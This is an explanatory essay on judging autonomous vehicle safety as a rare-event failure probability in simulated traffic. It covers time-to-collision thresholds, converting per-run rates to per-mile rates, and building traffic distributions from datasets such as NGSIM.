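# Assessing autonomous vehicle safety as the probability of rare failures in ordinary traffic

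## Safety as the probability of a rare event in ordinary traffic

One way to assess an autonomous vehicle is to estimate how often it would crash, or come dangerously close to crashing, in ordinary traffic. Engineers model the traffic as a probability distribution, run the vehicle's software in a simulator under conditions drawn from that distribution, and estimate the probability of a crash or near-crash. They use this method partly because serious crashes are so rare that assessing safety by road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers also count crashes on public roads, put cars through fixed sets of track tests, try to prove mathematically that the software is safe, and search in simulation for any situation that makes it crash.

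### One simulated drive

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tests driving software on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, about 2 km long. Six cars start between 80 and 120 metres along the road and drive towards the far end. Five serve as traffic, and the sixth runs the software under test, which takes in lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) and returns steering and throttle commands. Throughout the drive, the simulator computes the time-to-collision, meaning the time until the tested car and another would collide if both kept their current speed and heading, and it records the smallest value. A minimum of 6 seconds indicates an uneventful drive, while a minimum of 0.14 seconds indicates a crash or near-crash.

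The software that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, throttle and braking is the driving policy. One such simulated drive is a run. Before each run the experimenters let chance decide where every car starts, which way it points, how fast it is going (between 10 and 20 metres per second) and how the other five drivers behave. That last item takes up 404 numbers, the final layer of a neural network that imitates recorded human drivers. All these sampled conditions together are X, and the distribution they come from, which stands for ordinary traffic, is the base distribution, P₀. The safety measure, f, is the number that a run yields, low when the run was dangerous; here it is the minimum time-to-collision. The threshold, γ, is the value at or below which a run counts as a failure. The failure probability is then

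p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ )

or, in words, the share of runs that fail when the conditions turn up as often as they do in ordinary traffic.

For this policy, O'Kelly and colleagues sampled 1.3 million runs directly from P₀. With γ at 0.14 seconds, they estimated p at about 12 in a million (some sixteen failures in all), with a standard error of 3 in a million. With γ at 0.20 seconds, p was nearly 2 in a thousand. A failure probability therefore depends on the base distribution, the safety measure and the threshold as well as the driving policy.

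The experimenters only feed in X and read off f(X), so they can do the calculation without seeing inside the policy, whether it is a deep neural network, hand-written rules or a manufacturer's secret software. Engineers call this method black-box testing, and it matters a good deal in the dispute with advocates of formal verification.

### Why not prove the car safe?

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification in every situation that a mathematical model allows. It is the more ambitious aim, and it delivers more when it works. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), for example, a differential equation describes how the cars move, a control algorithm determines when to brake, and the proof shows that no implementation within the controller's permitted limits ever collides. Simulation is then unnecessary for establishing that the model is safe. However, the guarantee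 holds only within that model of physics, and testing is still needed to check that the model behaves as expected.

O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can write the specification. In their example, a car at a red light runs the light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, and nothing else happens. Whether that was correct driving depends on how much the manoeuvre endangered people nearby and whether the specification happens to forbid it. A rule with an exception for out-of-control trucks will need further exceptions, and people disagree about many of them.

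Other drivers can crash into anyone, and I think this second difficulty is the more serious obstacle to fully proving safety on public roads.

No driving policy is safe in every physically possible scenario, so an achievable specification has to exclude crashes that are not the car's fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) explain in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that the rules aim to prevent only accidents for which the car would be blamed. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that nobody can characterise blame completely and that any attempt relies on subjective notions of fault.

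Formal verification also scales poorly because it considers every possible execution, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and exhaustive verification of such systems is largely undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Neural networks add further difficulties. In 2018, Roohi and colleagues knew of no automatic tool that could prove the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety properties, or even express them. The 2023 proof shows progress since then, but for a controller that could be written down in full, unlike a network that steers from camera images.

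The truck example shows that a yes-or-no test of correct driving needs exceptions. But minimum time-to-collision does not measure whether a car should have run the red light either. A policy could run red lights repeatedly without hurting its score, as long as it never came near another car. Using a probability removes the need to write rules of blame, but makes the assessment depend on P₀, the estimated distribution of traffic. A proof does not depend on P₀, and O'Kelly and colleagues grant that verified subsystems are evidence of safe driving even if traffic drifts away from that distribution. They regard the two methods as complementary, which seems right.

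### Why not just look for crashes?

Falsification is the search for any conditions that make the system fail. It needs no proof and, in its basic form, no probabilities, and Corso and colleagues recommend it for discovering unknown failure modes. It is awkward for judging how safe a car is because it nearly always succeeds. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that in a setting such as city driving, it is trivial to show that failures exist. The search may also find very odd failures. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) complain in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* of collections of exotic scenarios that give engineers no idea what to fix first.

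Suppose two policies both crash when the car ahead brakes hard just as another swerves in from the side, which happens in one run in ten million. The second also crashes during an ordinary merge in one run in a thousand. A falsifier may return the same rare crash for both and stop, even though the second policy is about ten thousand times as likely to fail.

A refinement called most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest likelihood under a model of the environment. This would expose the bad merging, but it still finds only one failure, not the overall probability of failure. Only the failure probability gives a rate, because it includes every way of failing, weighted by how often its conditions arise. Regulators can compare this rate with a limit, and engineers can use it to track changes from month to month. Norden and colleagues, for instance, estimated that OpenPilot,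 a commercial driver-assistance system, fails once per 1,250 miles in simulated highway driving.

The same work also lets engineers rank failing runs by their probability density under P₀ and start with the likelier ones. This density applies to a single run, and a common kind of failure can be spread over many runs that each look unlikely, so it makes sense to group similar failures before ranking them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes the general point that estimating the probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, because failures turn up along the way and the likeliest of them is then easy to pick out. Finding a single crash does not give the overall failure probability, because it doesn't show how many others there are.

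### Where the idea came from

Software engineers used a version of this idea well before anyone applied it to cars. In 1993 John Musa, who worked on software reliability, described the operational profile, a list of everything users ask a system to do, with the probability of each item. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls for customers without pagers, 17% are unanswered voice calls for such customers, and 15% are faxes. This list corresponds to P₀. Reliability in this sense depends on the pattern of use, so the same program can be reliable for one group of customers and unreliable for another. Errors in the profile are a weak point that Musa recognized early, in his 1994 paper *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*.

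O'Kelly and colleagues do not cite Musa, so the resemblance may be coincidental. They do cite a University of Michigan group that had been estimating crash probabilities for automated cars under the name "accelerated evaluation". In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) took 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor and kept those in which the gap was closing. They fitted distributions to the speed of the car cutting in, the distance to it and the time-to-collision, then computed how often a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking would hit the car in front. To speed up the estimate, they made dangerous cut-ins more frequent in the simulation and corrected for that afterwards.

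Following another car is harder to model than a cut-in, because the driver ahead keeps making decisions. The lane-change model draws random values only once, at the moment of the cut-in. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) instead draws a new acceleration for the lead car at every time step, from a distribution that depends on the car's current speed and acceleration. Both papers argue that worst-case testing does not measure risk on real roads, because it ignores how often the worst case occurs.

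These earlier simulations had one other vehicle and used a simple mathematical model in place of the tested car's software. The 2018 experiment also estimated the probability of a rare event, but in a larger simulation that had five other cars with learned behaviour. In its main test, the simulator rendered camera images, and a neural network used them to steer the car. O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to test the whole system together because faults in complex systems often arise where components meet, and testing the components separately misses those faults.

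### The condition on P₀

O'Kelly and colleagues write that the failure probability is "only meaningful insofar as" the base distribution of road conditions and human driving behaviour "is estimable". A distribution is estimable when the available data and stated assumptions can determine it closely enough for the purpose.

The simulator will produce a failure probability p for any traffic distribution P₀, even an unrealistic one. Suppose two candidate distributions fit the recorded traffic equally well, but the policy fails once in 100,000 runs under one and once in 1,000 under the other. We then cannot tell from the recordings how safe the policy is, and more simulation will not help, because it only makes the estimate of p under each distribution more precise.

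One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, said its key premise was that one can estimate a model of the world. Another said that predicting humans is very hard and asked how accurately the simulated drivers matched real ones in data kept out of training. A year later, Norden and colleagues still called learning P₀ a challenging open problem. In 2020, Sinha and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that P₀ is known, which they note means that every failure lies inside the modelled domain by definition.

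Simulations can still be useful when the base distribution P₀ is poor. O'Kelly and colleagues maintain that their search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently in that case, and an engineer can fix a fault without knowing how often it would have mattered. But the rate and the ranking, which were the reasons to prefer a probability to falsification, both come from P₀ and are unreliable if it is wrong.

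The condition also determines the order of the work. The analyst first defines the event by choosing a safety measure, a threshold and the amount of driving that p refers to. The analyst then builds the base distribution, P₀, from traffic data and checks whether the data can support it. This check comes before computing p because even an accurate computation cannot correct a bad distribution. Computing p then requires special sampling methods because the failures are so rare. Once there is an estimate, the analyst determines how much errors in P₀ and in the simulator could change it, and only then compares it with the records of cars on real roads.

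## Choosing the safety measure, the threshold and the unit of exposure

Hayward introduced time-to-collision in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is.

### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

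TTC = distance / closing speed

Suppose the tested car drives at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 6 seconds. The driver ahead then brakes for two seconds and slows to 10 metres per second. If the tested car has not reacted by then, the gap is 30 metres, the closing speed is 20 metres per second, and the TTC is 1.5 seconds. The tested car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. TTC keeps falling at first, because the gap shrinks faster than the closing speed, and reaches its minimum of about 1.1 seconds, which is the run's score. The cars never get closer than 5 metres.

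In a simulator with several cars, time to collision has to be computed in every direction. O'Kelly and colleagues cast rays at evenly spaced angles all around the centre of the tested car. Each ray gives the distance to the first vehicle it hits and the speed at which that vehicle is approaching along the ray. The program divides the distance by the speed, and f(X) is the smallest result over all rays and time steps.

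Crashes score above zero because the rays start at the centre of the tested car. The simulator ends a run when two car bodies touch, and at that moment the centre is still some way from the other vehicle. If a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is closing at 10 metres per second, a front-end crash stops the run with 2.4 metres left and scores 0.24 seconds, while a crash into the side leaves 0.9 metres and scores 0.09 seconds. O'Kelly and colleagues note that sideswipes score lower than front-end or rear-end collisions. A gentler front-end crash, at 5 metres per second, would score 0.48 seconds.

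The videos that accompany the 2018 experiment include crashes with scores of 0.23, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, and a run that scored 0.23 seconds without a crash. No threshold therefore separates crashes from runs without one. With γ at 0.14 or 0.20 seconds, all four crashes would count as safe runs, so the failure probability at those thresholds is neither the probability of a crash nor an upper bound on it.

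Norden and colleagues changed the definition a year later. They used the time until the outlines of the two cars would meet, so contact corresponds to zero, and set γ at 0.1 seconds. The failures they count include both impacts and extremely dangerous near misses.

### How much the threshold matters

O'Kelly and colleagues evaluated the same 1.3 million runs at four thresholds. The last column is arithmetic from their estimates.

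| Threshold γ (seconds) | Estimated p, per million runs | Standard error | Failing runs, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 | 7.9 | 105 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 | 32 | 1,730 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 | 38 | 2,420 |

From the top row to the bottom row, p grows 150-fold while the threshold changes by 0.06 seconds, which is 60 centimetres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The step from 0.14 to 0.15 alone multiplies p by 6.5, while the standard error at 0.14 is only a quarter of the estimate. The choice of threshold therefore matters far more here than the sampling error. Some of the steepness probably comes from the rays, since a crash can only score very low if the closing speed is high or the contact is on the side. But Norden and colleagues, using the corrected definition and a different driving policy, also found a steep drop in probability, around 1 second.

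An analyst who chooses γ after seeing the results can therefore report almost any number. Fixing γ beforehand helps, and so does reporting p over a range of thresholds. If one policy has the lower p at every threshold, it ranks as safer whatever γ is chosen. If the curves of p against γ cross, one policy has more close calls and the other has more of the most severe ones, which p at a single threshold wouldn't show.

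### What else could count as failure

The obvious alternative is to count collisions, which needs no threshold, and nobody disputes that collisions matter. But Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of 43 such measures, object that a yes-or-no record of accidents fails to pick out critical situations that ended well. A run in which the car narrowly misses a truck gets the same score as a run on an empty road. A yes-or-no score also makes the estimate harder to compute, because the sampling methods that speed it up move gradually from safe runs towards dangerous ones, and the score doesn't show which safe runs came closer to a collision.

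Minimum distance is a continuous measure, but it doesn't account for speed. Cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass within a metre or two of each other without danger.

Required braking takes in both. For a car following another that holds its speed, the deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Two situations with the same TTC can require quite different decelerations. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds and needs to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, the TTC is again 2 seconds, but the car needs to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Dividing the required deceleration by the car's maximum deceleration gives the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. If the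 car can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, the second situation has a brake threat number of 0.63 in the dry and 1.25 in the wet, although the TTC is 2 seconds in both.

TTC also works badly outside simple car-following. It assumes that both road users hold their course and speed. At an intersection, two cars projected this way seldom reach the same place at the same instant, so TTC is infinite in many plainly dangerous situations. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on it alone for urban intersections. When they chose among measures for a left turn across oncoming traffic, they discarded TTC and kept post-encroachment time, among others. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it.

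The way a measure is computed can also cause it to miss crashes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, simulated cars cutting in on a German motorway and applied three criteria: a collision, a TTC below 1 second, and a brake threat number above 0.8. They computed TTC and the brake threat number only for a vehicle in front. Some cars cut in so late that they hit the tested car from the side without ever being in front of it, so the TTC criterion missed those crashes. Casting rays in all directions, as in the 2018 experiment, avoids this problem.

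None of these measures reflects how severe a crash is. Accident researchers measure severity by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. Westhofen and colleagues quote Joksch's rule that the probability of a two-vehicle collision being fatal is about (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. If two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, each undergoes a delta-v of 10, and the rule gives a probability of about 1%. Doubling the closing speed multiplies the probability by sixteen, to about 16%. An analyst can estimate expected deaths instead of a failure probability by weighting each crash by this probability and averaging over runs.

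Deaths are so rare that estimating their probability takes a very large number of runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the United States in 2023, which is between one and two deaths per billion runs of 200 metres. Many studies use a looser event, such as a near miss, mainly because its probability can be estimated with far fewer runs.

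### Whether to count blame

TTC does not depend on who caused the danger. If another driver hits the tested car while it waits at a red light, the run counts as a failure. O'Kelly and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they don't have to define fault, and P₀ already weights such crashes by how often they happen in traffic. The method does not require leaving fault out, though. Norden and colleagues point out that an analyst can build a measure of blame into f.

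United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The proposed test of preventability is to simulate a skilled and attentive human driver in the same situation. One of the regulation's model drivers starts braking 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and brakes at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared. Using this comparison instead of a theory of fault answers much of the objection that fault is subjective.

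Counting crashes regardless of blame can also understate the difference between policies. Suppose 10 runs in a million end in a crash that no driver could prevent, and policy A adds 1 preventable crash while policy B adds 5. The totals are 11 and 15, so B looks about a third worse, although it causes five times as many preventable crashes.

But the comparison with a model driver has weaknesses too. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran four driver models and found that the number of failures depended heavily on the model, so which failures count as preventable depends on the model chosen. The test also takes the situation as given. If a policy habitually drives too close and ends up in a position from which nobody could escape, the test will count the crash as unpreventable. A policy that brakes sharply for no reason may also be hit from behind repeatedly, with the other driver blamed each time.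 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed rules that define a dangerous situation by minimum distances to the side and ahead, but Westhofen and colleagues cite criticism that such rules don't account for some braking manoeuvres, slopes, changing road surfaces and errors in perception.

It seems best to leave blame out of f and assess it afterwards. The analyst estimates p for all failures, then replays the failing runs with a model driver in place of the tested car's policy and reports the share that driver would have avoided. This gives regulators the figure they want, and the total still includes crashes that the policy made more likely but was not to blame for.

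### Do near misses predict crashes?

When γ lies above the point of contact, p is at least partly a probability of near misses. It is relevant to safety only if near misses are correlated with crashes.

Hard braking is loosely linked to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did, which makes such data attractive. After adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes, stretches with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and the link was statistically significant. It was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm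 is the natural one, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. The braking data came from a single month, September 2025, and the crashes from earlier years, so the link can only reflect things that change slowly, such as the layout of the road.

That evidence is about places where people were driving. It doesn't automatically apply to a driving policy, because the number of near misses per crash depends on how the driver avoids crashing. Westhofen and colleagues note that an automated car may avoid a crash by steering at the last second, which people seldom attempt. A policy with very fast reactions might have many encounters at 1 second and hardly any crashes. One that fails to detect a stopped vehicle might crash without having had any near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* reasonably concludes that measures of this kind are reliable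 for ranking the severity of encounters but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. It adds that there is no agreed threshold for danger between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and that countless encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way from near misses to an absolute rate. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) with bringing it to crash prediction, as an alternative to assuming a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses, which is hard to keep stable. In the usual version the analyst collects all encounters with a TTC below some cut-off, say 1.5 seconds, and looks at how far below it they go. A standard result says that for a strict enough cut-off these shortfalls approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A crash is a shortfall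 of the full 1.5 seconds. The share of encounters that would end in one is then

R = (1 + ξ × 1.5 / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Small changes in ξ change R greatly. With σ at 0.3 seconds, R is about 1 in 150 when ξ is close to 0, 1 in 1,000 when ξ is −0.1, 1 in 10,000 when ξ is −0.15, and zero when ξ is −0.2. Analysts have to estimate ξ from encounters that stopped short of a crash, and Li, Cao and colleagues call the assumptions about the shape of the tail strong and hard to verify. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that collision estimates from recorded driving also depend heavily on which safety measure the analyst uses.

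Still, the method has had some success in simulated traffic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares predictions for five signalised intersections in Leeds with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. Liu and colleagues simulated the morning peak hour five times at each intersection, using a conventional rule-based traffic model and a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Extrapolating from the network's near misses gave crash frequencies in line with the records. The rule-based model, which they had not calibrated to these intersections beyond matching traffic volumes, gave no meaningful prediction. Counting the crashes in the network's simulations also worked poorly, as they had expected, because its training recordings contain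 hardly any crashes.

The result comes from only five intersections with human drivers, but it is directly relevant to the choice of γ. If the threshold is set at actual contact, p depends on how the simulated drivers behave in the last half-second before an impact, where a model learned from ordinary traffic has the least data. A somewhat higher threshold relies on behaviour that the recordings do contain, though it raises the question of whether near misses matter.

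Extrapolation overlooks dangerous states that never become conflicts because, as *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) explains, they never enter the tail from which the method extrapolates. For example, a car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision (TTC). Simulation can partly avoid this limit, because the driver ahead will brake in some of the sampled runs, and the tailgating then lowers the score.

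### From runs to miles

Regulators and insurers think in miles, so a probability of failure per run means little to them. Norden and colleagues derived their failure rate per mile for OpenPilot from about 1 failure in 10,000 runs. Each run lasted at most 10 seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so it covered about 200 metres. Ten thousand runs therefore covered about 2,000 kilometres, which gives one failure in about 1,250 miles.

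The multiplication treats 10,000 separate runs as if they were one long drive. On a real drive, each 10-second stretch begins where the previous one ended, with gaps and speeds that the driving policy helped create. In the simulation, the starting state is random. Norden and colleagues drew each of the six cars' positions independently within a 500-metre stretch and their speeds independently between 15 and 25 metres per second, from distributions they chose rather than fitted to data. Such a draw can place the tested car close behind a much slower one, a situation that a careful policy would never have allowed to arise. Because the minimum TTC is taken over the whole simulation, including its first instant, a run can fail before the policy has done anything. On the other hand, 10 seconds may be too short for dangers that build up slowly, such as a queue forming over the next hill.

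The effect on the rate can be large. Suppose that of 100 failures in a million runs, 90 come from bad starting positions and 10 from the driving that follows. The conversion still gives 1 failure in about 1,250 miles, while the rate for continuous driving is 1 in about 12,500. Lengthening the runs would reveal this. At 20 seconds there would be 110 failures, 90 from the start and 20 from the driving, and the converted rate would improve to 1 in about 2,260 miles although the policy had not changed. If the rate stays the same when the runs get longer, that is a reasonable sign that the starting states are not producing it. Another remedy is to let the simulated traffic run for a while before scoring begins.

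The mix of starting conditions also determines what kind of miles the test measures. Every run had five other cars nearby, so none of the 1,250 miles was on an empty road. The weather formula produces rain in about 42% of runs, more than most highways get, and heavy rain was one of the two conditions in which the system's camera software tended to fail. The figure therefore applies to miles driven in that simulated weather.

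Some study designs give results that cannot be converted to a rate per mile. The motorway recordings that de Gelder and Op den Camp used contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they replayed each cut-in ten times, with the time gap between the cars set at values from 2 seconds down to 0.2. This is a sensible way to compare criteria, but the share of runs that fail depends on the grid of gaps and does not measure how often such gaps occur. An estimate per event can be converted if the frequency of the event is known. The Michigan group's lane-change model, for example, gives a crash probability per cut-in, and multiplying it by the number of cut-ins per mile gives a rate per mile for that kind of crash. The frequency of cut-ins has to come from recorded traffic, and so do realistic starting gaps and speeds.

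## Building the base distribution from traffic data

A base distribution has to describe the starting positions and speeds of vehicles, how other road users behave after that, the weather and light, and the road layout. Published work tends to model the first two and fix the others. O'Kelly and colleagues used a single stretch of Interstate 80. A newer environment from the University of Michigan reproduces Mcity, the university's test site for automated cars, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. Fixing these conditions is acceptable if the tested car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times its makers designed it for, is equally narrow. Otherwise the failure probability covers only part of the driving the car will do.

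### A run as a chain of probabilities

The Michigan group's method appears in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They write the probability of a complete run as

P(x) = P(s(0)) ∏ P(u(k) | s(k)), with k running from 0 to T

x is one particular run, s(k) is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at time step k, and u(k) is what the other vehicles do at that step. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means the factors for all the steps are multiplied together. Suppose that 1 run in 100 starts with the tested car 15 metres behind a lorry, that a lorry in that state brakes hard 1 time in 1,000, and that in the next state it brakes hard again half the time. The probability of this opening is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in a million. The tested car's actions have no factor because they come from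 its driving policy.

There are too few recordings to estimate the probability of a whole stretch of traffic directly. Learning how people act in a given state is more manageable, because every tenth of a second of recorded driving is an example of what someone did.

The formula relies on the Markov assumption that what drivers do next depends only on the present state, not on how it came about. This is reasonable for ordinary cruising but can be badly wrong for accidents. Suppose drivers are inattentive 1% of the time and the simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second. If it draws attentiveness independently at every step, a three-second lapse requires 30 inattentive draws in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Real drivers have lapses this long when they read text messages. The simulated traffic would therefore contain the right amount of inattention but practically none of the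 crashes that result from it.

The usual remedy is to make the driver's condition part of the state, for instance by storing how much longer a lapse will last. In a related approach, the I-80 model draws the drivers' character at the start of a run and keeps it fixed, so the Markov assumption has to hold only for drivers of a given character.

### Drivers learned from video of Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues trained their driver models on NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a collection of highway recordings published by the US Department of Transportation. For the I-80 recordings, cameras on a tall building filmed about half a kilometre of road for 45 minutes in April 2005, and software extracted each vehicle's position for every tenth of a second of footage.

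The most straightforward way to learn from such data is to train a neural network to predict what the recorded driver did next. When the network then drives a simulated car, a small error puts the car in a position slightly different from any in the recordings. The network has no training examples for that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

O'Kelly and colleagues therefore used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. The generator drives the car. It takes as input the car's size, speed and position in the lane, the curve of the road, three flags (for a collision, leaving the road and going backwards), and the distance and closing speed along 20 simulated laser beams. It outputs a mean and a variance for the throttle and for the steering, and the simulator draws the commands from the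 resulting normal distributions. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the recordings.

The generator's reward for each action is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action is real. An action with D = 0.1 earns about 0.11, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.3. As the discriminator improves during training, only more lifelike driving earns a high reward. Because the generator drives in simulation throughout training, it encounters states that never occurred on the day of filming. The version that O'Kelly and colleagues chose adds a third network that predicts the next state, so the training algorithm can calculate how a steering command affects the rewards several steps later.

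Earlier work by Kuefler and others found that GAIL drivers trained on NGSIM resembled human drivers in their speeds, accelerations and times to collision, and in how often they changed lanes, braked hard and crashed. This is evidence for individual driver models, but P₀ requires a population of drivers.

To get a distribution of driver behavior, O'Kelly and colleagues trained several generators and fitted a normal distribution to their weights. Only the 404 numbers in the last layer vary, and they are drawn before each run. This layer connects 100 neurons to four outputs and adds a constant to each output. The roughly 30,000 weights in the earlier layers stay fixed.

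A normal distribution over 404 numbers requires a covariance matrix, which describes how the weights vary together and has 81,810 separate entries. O'Kelly and colleagues had fewer models than weights, and a covariance matrix computed directly from so few examples has no inverse. The sampling methods used later need the normal density, whose formula contains this inverse. They therefore used the graphical lasso, which estimates the inverse directly and penalises large entries, so that many of them come out as exactly zero. A zero means that, once all the other weights are known, knowing one of the two weights gives no further information about the other.

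It is doubtful whether the result describes how human drivers vary. The generators all imitate the same recordings, so much of the difference between them may come from chance in training. O'Kelly and colleagues compare the method to ways of expressing uncertainty about a network's weights. But more recordings reduce uncertainty about how people drive without reducing the differences between timid and reckless drivers.

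Another oddity is that each run draws the 404 numbers only once and uses them for all five surrounding cars. Each car still draws its own throttle and steering commands, but all five are similarly aggressive or calm. Real traffic more often has one aggressive driver among four calm ones, and the danger to the tested car may be quite different in that case.

### The starting conditions on I-80

O'Kelly and colleagues "postulated" the part of P₀ that covers starting positions, angles and speeds, rather than deriving it from the recordings. They gave each quantity a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump whose density falls to zero at both ends of a fixed range. The means and standard deviations below are calculated from their formulas.

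| Starting condition | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the road | 80 to 120 m | 100 m | 8.9 m |
| Offset from the centre of the lane | −0.25 to 0.25 m | 0 m | 0.11 m |
| Angle from straight ahead | −3.6° to 3.6° | 0° | 1.6° |
| Speed | 10 to 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 2.2 m/s |

No car in this traffic can start at a standstill or at 25 metres per second. The draws are also independent, as in the OpenPilot test, so fast cars start no further apart than slow ones. NGSIM contains the position and speed of every vehicle in view, so fitting these distributions was possible. Beta distributions are convenient, though, because the sampling method can change their shape without changing their limits.

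When O'Kelly and colleagues used their algorithm to search for dangerous conditions, it boxed in the tested car and raised the speed of the cars behind it by 20%. So the danger in this traffic depends partly on quantities whose frequencies the experimenters chose themselves.

### What is wrong with NGSIM

NGSIM has been popular because it is free and shows every vehicle at once, including how each one reacts to its neighbours. Its main weakness is measurement error. Software located the vehicles in video, and users calculate speeds and accelerations from the changes in position, which magnifies small errors. If a single position is 10 centimetres too far forward, the calculated speed is 1 metre per second too high over the 0.1-second interval before it and 1 metre per second too low over the next. The calculated acceleration at that moment is then wrong by 20 metres per second squared, nearly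 three times the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road.

Smoothing the trajectories removes such spikes, but it also flattens real emergency braking, the behaviour that matters most here. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) re-extracted trajectories from the I-80 video. They concluded that cleaning up the published trajectories cannot repair the errors, because the software sometimes lost track of where the vehicle was.

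The recordings also cover only one road on one afternoon, as the rush hour built up. Congested traffic often moves more slowly than 10 metres per second, the lowest speed in the simulation. Between five and six thousand vehicles crossed the half-kilometre in view, driving less than 2,000 miles in total. At 3 crashes per million miles, roughly the rate that the Michigan group uses for human drivers, we would expect fewer than 0.006 crashes over that distance.

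### Counting what drivers do

The Michigan group started with more data and a simpler model. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) used naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's everyday driving without experimental instructions. One source was a programme in which 108 drivers, aged 20 to 70, each drove an instrumented car for six weeks. The other had 98 cars equipped to record nearby vehicles and lane markings. From both sources, they kept the driving done at 20 to 40 metres per second in daylight on dry roads, about 8,200 hours.

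The model divides highway driving into six situations: having nobody ahead, following another car, and four kinds of lane change that differ in which neighbours are present. Within each situation, it divides the possible states into small cells. In car-following, a cell is a combination of the driver's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Counting how often drivers in each cell chose each acceleration, then smoothing the counts, gives a large table of P(u | s) estimated almost directly from the data.

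To simulate a car, the program looks up the car's current cell and draws one action from the combined probabilities of changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and each possible acceleration. It repeats this for every car at every step. The simulation is simplified in that a car changing lanes holds its speed, and a car with no vehicle ahead never changes lanes.

The table has the advantage of not assuming that driving behaviour follows a particular formula or distribution. Traffic engineers have long had formulas for how one car follows another, often with normally distributed noise added, and these reproduce traffic jams quite well. But Yan and colleagues point out that real variation in driving often isn't normally distributed, and that a formula good enough for predicting congestion may still give a wrong accident rate.

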